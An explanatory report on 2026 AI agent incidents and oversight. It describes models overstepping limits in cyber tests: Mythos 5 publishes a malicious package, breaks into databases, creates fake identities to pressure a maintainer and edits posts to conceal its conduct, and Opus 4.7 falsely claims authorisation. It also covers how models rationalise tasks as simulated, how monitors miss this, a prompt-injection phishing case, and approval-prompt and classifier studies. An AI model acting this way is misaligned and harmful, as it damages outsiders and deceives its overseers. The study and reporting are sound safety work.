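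Mythos 5 went furthest. It found instructions in the exercise for employees to install a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional employees to install it. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a number before it got an account another way. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security firms that check new software. One leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

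The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that had accidentally disabled its own target. The task was now impossible, so the model tried to give up, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party and read one person's private information.

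### Mistaken or reckless?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). It had told the models that they were offline, and they had believed it, "arguably reasonably". Even then, it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. At first, the transcripts seem to support Anthropic's judgement. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that this wasn't the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was in fact the correct year.

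In September Anthropic withdrew this account, admitting that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now found two faults in the models themselves. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on (biased reasoning), and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). The company was most concerned about Mythos 5.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and the copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias, but part of it may come from Anthropic's own prompt, because the fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet.

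The prompt is a weaker explanation for the timing of the model's doubts. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share had dropped to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the package went online, although the prompt hadn't changed. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

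Anthropic then used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript after changing something it has seen or written. If the model had attacked only because of a false belief, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
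| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% of runs |
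| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that everything was simulated | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that everything was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the target in about 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | Engaged with the target in about 23% of runs, almost always only to read |
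| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged with the target |

Signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. At the point where it committed to its plan, it noted that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without these signs and 88% with them, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. One unambiguous line did stop it, so the facts mattered to it, but it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue, and the statement in the prompt was a lasting source of doubt.

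Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It described the company as real in 89% of follow-up answers and claimed authorisation to attack in 75%. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation. Anthropic had found the internal research model's decision to stop encouraging in July, but that decision now looks lucky.

Anthropic also tried tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

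The choice of model also made a large difference. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. They are also hard to interpret, because in every harmful run the model correctly called at least part of its surroundings fake.

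Training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic had prepared a few training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without, and released the second because employees found it more usable. It now says leaving them out was a mistake. Many of its other training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that they teach models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, a model can make that assumption without a prompt telling it to. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake.

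### The UK test with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models before and after release. In a July 2026 test, AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them conditions like those of a capable human attacker and to let them download the tools they needed. It also switched off the developers' classifiers.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

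In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

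AISI had deliberately provided the internet connection, so the agents presumably weren't told they were offline. Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as "personas". Apparently, a hacking exercise alone can suggest to a model that its targets are simulated. AISI blames several features of its own design. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as newer models became more capable.

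In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), with a summary for general readers in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The researchers returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and let it continue with simulated responses from the outside world. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real.

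After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. Also inserting a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced that to three runs out of 25.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped Mythos 5 every time. Where the information appeared probably explains the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the last thing the model saw before acting, when the model had not yet published anything. AISI put its facts in a summary of past work, when the model was about to carry out a plan it had already prepared. Anthropic's scope reminder lost more than half of its effect within three turns, so a fact included in a summary may have little effect.

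Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all in favour of a simulation. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such files too. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer could not be real because responsible testers would never authorise an attack on a stranger.

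Other models behaved similarly, but less often. In 100 simulated scenarios with a specified target, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic measured much higher rates for these last two models, 31% and 33%, at least partly because it also counted lesser acts such as faking an identity. AISI can't tell whether the newer Claude models have better values or are better at recognising tests of their conduct. These models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did.

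Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. Anthropic had previously written that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's four earlier incidents, but Claude did try to do so in the AISI case. Anthropic described severe overreach and dishonesty in that case, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). In July, by contrast, it had viewed its own incidents as mainly operational failures.

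### How much harm did the statement do?

The claim that there was no internet probably contributed to at least two of Anthropic's four incidents. Mythos 5 and the internal research model both constantly cited the simulation, and both stopped when Anthropic removed all doubt that the systems were real. The other two cases are less clear. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, though it described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. The claim may still have misled both models about what they had permission to access. A model that is told it has no internet access, but can reach a company's website, could conclude that the organisers arranged that access. Similarly, Opus 4.7 judged the company to be in scope partly because it was reachable from the exercise network.

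But the AISI incident suggests that Mythos 5 didn't need the statement. The statement also can't have been enough to cause an attack by itself, because other models often held back when Anthropic placed them at the same points in the transcripts. For instance, at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of runs.

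Anthropic doesn't report the most direct test, which is to run the same exercise on the same open network without the statement. In July it suggested that telling Claude about the internet might have changed its behaviour, but its September experiments varied the evidence around the statement and kept the statement itself the same. Without that comparison, nobody can measure how much the statement contributed to the harm. The open connection clearly mattered more, because without it the statement could not have led to any harm to outsiders.

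The statement may have done further damage by giving the model a justification that could also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

It is better for a prompt to say "attack only these machines" than "You have no internet access," because the instruction still applies when a misconfigured network makes the claim about access false. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiments with Opus 4.7 support this, because the model ignored evidence that the company was real but mostly respected a notice forbidding access. But a list of targets can't replace a closed network. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most of AISI's simulated scenarios, even though each one specified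 a target.

A working way to quit would also have helped the early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target.

### The case for testing without filters

Unfiltered testing is still a useful safeguard, because it shows what a model can do before criminals find out, and developers use the results to decide which protections a release needs. For example, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that an earlier model in the series was a step up from its predecessors, especially at multi-stage attacks. A filter would have hidden much of this improvement.

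The test conditions also resemble some real deployments. AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited security partners without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

Sealing every test completely would make some of them less informative. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks did not reveal misconduct this severe, which emerged only when models ran for many hours on networks that included real systems. Models may also recognize that an environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so nobody can be sure that it would behave the same way on a real network.

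But a test can be unfiltered without giving the model access to strangers. Measuring skill requires switching off the filters, which can be done on a sealed network. The only reasons for an open connection are realism and the need to download tools, and AISI now thinks it can provide much of both by controlling more precisely which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent during a test and checking that tasks have a legitimate solution.

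The tests of 2026 were almost certainly better than no testing at all. The known damage was break-ins at a handful of organisations, and the results influence how developers protect models that many people use. But the tests were plainly worse than the same tests on a properly restricted network would have been, because they exposed outsiders to attack while adding little to what was learned about how well the models could hack. They did show how badly Mythos 5 could behave, but neither Anthropic nor AISI was trying to learn that, and the people whose systems it attacked had not agreed to take part.

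## When does human approval make agents less safe?

Developers can't seal off everything an agent might damage, especially when it runs on a user's own computer. They usually fall back on approval prompts, which ask a person to accept or reject an action before it happens. At launch, Claude Code relied almost entirely on these prompts. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were programmers, who could tell what a command would do.

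Human approval protects people only when reviewers have few enough decisions to think about each one, and the time and expertise to judge it. They also need information from some source other than the agent, and they need to see each request before any harm occurs. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) sets out similar conditions, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

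Coding agents violate these conditions in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked a user to approve a dense shell script when the user had asked it to replace a single word in a file. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script.

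Sometimes the approval prompt came too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run on a Claude Code user's machine before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code ran it on startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

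### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts increased. The approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude asked users to approve whole plans, they rejected 39% of them. This suggests that people can still say no, although they may reject a plan because of taste rather than danger.

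As of June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

New users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions with Claude, while users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

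That strategy may well be better, but it works only if the user notices the problem in time and can repair the damage. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, nobody could fully undo the damage. It is also hard to know how much automatic approval is a considered strategy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and so may be poor evidence of growing trust.

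### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

People often quote the 93% figure as proof that approval prompts have failed, but it can't prove that by itself, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and deserves approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Three imaginary reviewers handle them as follows:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected |
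|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the dangerous requests | 99% | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Rejects the dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones | 93% | 10 of 10 | 60 |
| Rejects 70 requests at random | 93% | 0.7 of 10, on average | about 69 |

The perfect reviewer has the highest approval rate of the three, and the two who approve 93% are very different from each other. So the rise from 93% to 97% might mean that users had become more careless, or that Claude was proposing fewer bad actions.

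The share of dangerous requests that reviewers stop matters most. Measuring it requires planting requests known to be dangerous among ordinary ones. Anthropic did this in 2026 through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. At that rate, reviewers would stop one or two of the ten dangerous requests in the example above.

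Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic checker that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have stopped 943. If the testers had done as well on those 116 as they did overall, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

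Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the vendor did not randomly assign how many prompts each tester saw, so some of those who saw 50 or more may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

People may do better than 13.6% in real work, because the testers were using someone else's code in a purpose-built environment, where a bad approval would do them no harm. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let most of them through. Anthropic had a stake in the result, since it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans a week after publishing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but he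 points to the 11% that auto mode missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Rare dangers and trusted machines

Psychologists knew long before AI agents that people overlook things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and give that answer sooner.

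Some of these misses are slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect nearly vanished when volunteers could go back and correct their last answer, though Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches. The percentages don't carry over to approval prompts, because reading commands differs from searching pictures. But the conditions are similar, since dangerous requests are rare and an approved command usually runs before the reviewer can correct a mistake.

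*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's signals instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups had the same instruments, but those with the aid had stopped watching them as closely.

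The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem is hard to eliminate through design. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who no longer does the job loses the skill needed to take over. Approval prompts for agents follow the same pattern, because the programmer who reviews the agent's commands now writes few themselves.

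Experiments with AI agents now show similar failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

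In this study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and under 6 minutes on those where they missed it.

An obvious failure made participants more attentive, but only briefly. Those who had just seen the agent's code fail the checks fixed the hidden fault in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These groups are small, but the pattern is consistent with people judging the agent by its latest result.

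*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40% of those seven. They let the assistant read the user's private messages in about a third of cases.

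Participants in Yan's study stopped 60% of unwanted actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The low-prevalence effect may explain part of the gap, since more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. Yan also described each action in plain language and asked for only 18 decisions. However, Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as unwanted, though most participants approved it and many of them may have wanted it.

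Yan's results suggest that fatigue is not the whole problem, because fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. One group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. The comparison is imperfect because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared, and because Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended. Participants in all groups felt about equally in control.

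The interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Plans seem to help mainly by preventing problematic actions.

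### How approval can add harm

A reviewer who stops 14% of dangerous actions is still better than no reviewer if nothing else changes. The main drawback is then the time it takes. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and at that rate 1,000 prompts take more than two hours. Approval becomes dangerous when a developer or user counts on the reviewer and therefore gives the agent more freedom.

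Suppose reviewers stop a share *c* of dangerous actions, but the agent attempts *k* times as many as it would without review, because people trust the review and have relaxed other limits. Then *k*(1 − *c*) times as many dangerous actions get through as would without review. If the actions are equally serious in both cases, human approval does net harm when *k* is greater than 1/(1 − *c*).

| Share of dangerous actions stopped | Increase in attempts that cancels the benefit |
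|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 5% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 16% |
| 60% (Yan's participants, approving every action) | about 150% |
| 89% (auto mode on the testers' commands) | about 810% |

Nobody has measured *k*, so we don't know whether approval prompts have done net harm anywhere. But when reviewers are tired, relaxing other limits even slightly can do more harm than the review prevents, and there are signs that people do relax them. Anthropic released Claude Code with approval prompts before building a sandbox for it. Codex and the code editor Cursor have sandboxes on by default, but when a command fails inside one, they ask the user to approve running it again without the sandbox. A careless click then removes a barrier that would otherwise have stayed in place. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in Claude Code, where a "fatigued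 approval click" can let a command run outside its sandbox.

Approval prompts can also lead people to give up protection altogether, as Don Norman's conscientious workers did when they propped open the locked door. User review had failed in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them what would happen (some reports fall into both groups). These figures show that approval usually fails because users have stopped deciding whether to allow each action. They don't give the rate of failure in normal use, because public complaints over-represent disasters.

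Even a refusal may achieve less than the user expects. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Attackers may also exploit human approval by wearing reviewers down or showing them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action, according to Google DeepMind work described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

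Anthropic has conceded that manual approval, which is meant to provide oversight, "could arguably have the opposite effect" because some users stop paying attention. In its production data, among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the difference may not be due to the mode. Auto mode is also a safeguard, so the comparison can't show whether manual approval was worse than having no safeguard.

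#### Who takes the blame

Approval also changes who is responsible. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight justifies the use of flawed algorithms and agencies and vendors can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

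Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting it. The public would also get a say. The argument concerns officials who make decisions about other people, so it applies less well to a programmer using a coding assistant, who can choose the tool and usually bears much of the damage. Still, each logged approval makes a mistake look like the user's decision, even if the prompt was unreadable, and a vendor with such a log is under less pressure to make the product safer. The sources on coding agents don't measure this effect.

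#### When the user brings the attack

Approval prompts treat the user as the one person who can be trusted. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attack came through the user, and Claude sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The email looked like a normal request from a colleague, roughly "can you run this for me?", with a ready-to-paste prompt that read mostly like routine setup instructions. All 25 attempts used this one prompt, so the result measures how reliably Claude obeyed it, not how many employees would fall for the email.

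An approval prompt would have left the decision to the person the attacker had already fooled. An automatic checker that compares actions with what the user wants has the same weakness. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders, that auto mode is designed never to approve, even on request. A user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand, and an attacker could use a persuasive email to get them to do so. Approval leaves a similar gap with remote tools, because their owners can change what the tools do after the user has approved them.

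### Sandboxes and automatic checkers

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox on the user's machine. Inside it, Claude can read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands, but it can't use the network by default. Because the sandbox limits the damage, most actions no longer need a prompt, and prompts fell by 84%. In the earlier example, 1,000 requests would shrink to 160. If those still included all ten dangerous ones, one request in 16 would be dangerous instead of one in 100, which should make them easier to notice. Anthropic doesn't report whether users became more attentive.

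A sandbox takes effort to use because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that require the network or the rest of the computer don't work without an exception. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites or access to graphics processors, and users then turned off every protection. Because the project folder stays writable, an agent can still delete valuable work inside the sandbox.

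Auto mode is meant for actions that a sandbox would obstruct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. A classifier examines the rest, first making a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasoning at length about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

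In Anthropic's first tests, this process missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 actions, compared with 10,000 for the 0.4%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

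Independent researchers got much worse results by choosing harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits were deliberately vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused those tasks on a later version and added others. All the results in this table are for Claude Code's auto mode:

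| Test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: deliberately vague tasks | 81% | 32% of those the classifier checked |
| Yang and colleagues: similar tasks, as first worded | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions, with permitted limits stated | 8% | 2% |

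Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's figure, because the work was so different. Part of the 81% comes from actions that never reached the classifier, since Claude often got the same effect by editing a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier missed 70% of the actions that did reach it.

In one task studied by Yang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to remove old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The checker approved because nobody had told it that the agent should delete only the user's own files. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help. But when the researchers stated the limits and ran the tasks again from the start,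 none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The results for Claude Code are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and when the checker judged those same actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A human reviewer has an advantage here, because the user knows whose files were supposed to be deleted and a classifier that reads only the request does not. The size of that advantage is unknown, since neither team asked people to judge the same actions, and it can only help if the approval prompt says whose files they are and the user reads it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August 2026, when it had much better results, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

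The 13.6% is compatible with the concession, because the figure describes what hurried people do with a stream of prompts, while the concession is about what a careful person can do. Auto mode is clearly an improvement for a developer who has already turned the prompts off, but a bank engineer who makes five changes a day to a live database and reads each one would probably be worse off with it. Microsoft has similarly argued to American officials that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

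Auto mode has a better record against hidden malicious instructions, mostly because the models themselves resist them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop in this test.

Another approach is to let the agent work and ask the user at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user can judge results instead of guessing what a command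 will do, and has a chance to correct a hasty answer, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did. But a leaked password can't be taken back, so YoloFS still has to get the user's permission before an agent opens sensitive files. The user also has to read the list of changes at the end.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by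 name. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The law is therefore expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. An ordinary coding assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses, though an agent that screens job applicants would be.

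Article 14 requires more than an approval button, and a company that gave its overseers only a stream of unreadable prompts would struggle to show that they understood what they were approving. The article's weakness is that it relies on overseers being aware of the risks. Dissanayake and colleagues told their programmers beforehand that a passed check didn't guarantee correct code, but the programmers still missed most of the hidden faults. A provider could meet the duty far more convincingly by measuring how many serious errors its overseers catch, though the article doesn't explicitly require this.

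## Do limits per account and walls between customers still stop misuse?

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't have a person approve every request, so it relies on automatic controls attached to accounts. A rate limit caps how much each account can use the service in a given time, and separation between customers keeps each account's data away from the others. Both kinds of control rely on an account being a good stand-in for a person or company, which wasn't true for the most determined misusers in 2025 and 2026.

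### How a rate limit works

Anthropic, like many providers, limits each account's requests with a *token bucket*. The bucket holds permits (called tokens, but different from the word fragments that models process). New permits arrive at a fixed rate until the bucket is full, each request uses one up, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds *b* permits and *r* new ones arrive per second, an account can make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds. With a full bucket of 60 and one new permit a second, a customer could send 120 requests in the first minute but only 60 a minute after that. A bucket that holds a single permit allows the same long-run rate without the initial burst.

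Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate caps on requests, input text, output text and monthly spending, all of which apply to a whole organisation. In November 2026, the lowest standard tier allowed 1,000 requests a minute to the Opus 4 models and $500 of spending a month. The highest allowed 10,000 requests a minute and $200,000 a month. New customers may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as a protection against fraud.

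Rate limits also share out computing capacity and prevent surprise bills, whoever the customer is. As a safeguard against misuse, they rest on three assumptions: each account belongs to one actor, accounts are too costly for anyone to have thousands of them, and heavy use is a sign of danger.

### One actor with thousands of accounts

Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends more than 10,000 requests a day, and someone wants to send a million in a day. From one account, that is 100 times the threshold, but spread over 1,000 accounts, it is only 1,000 requests each. The person can avoid review by adding accounts, so the limit's strength depends on how hard or expensive it is to get another one.

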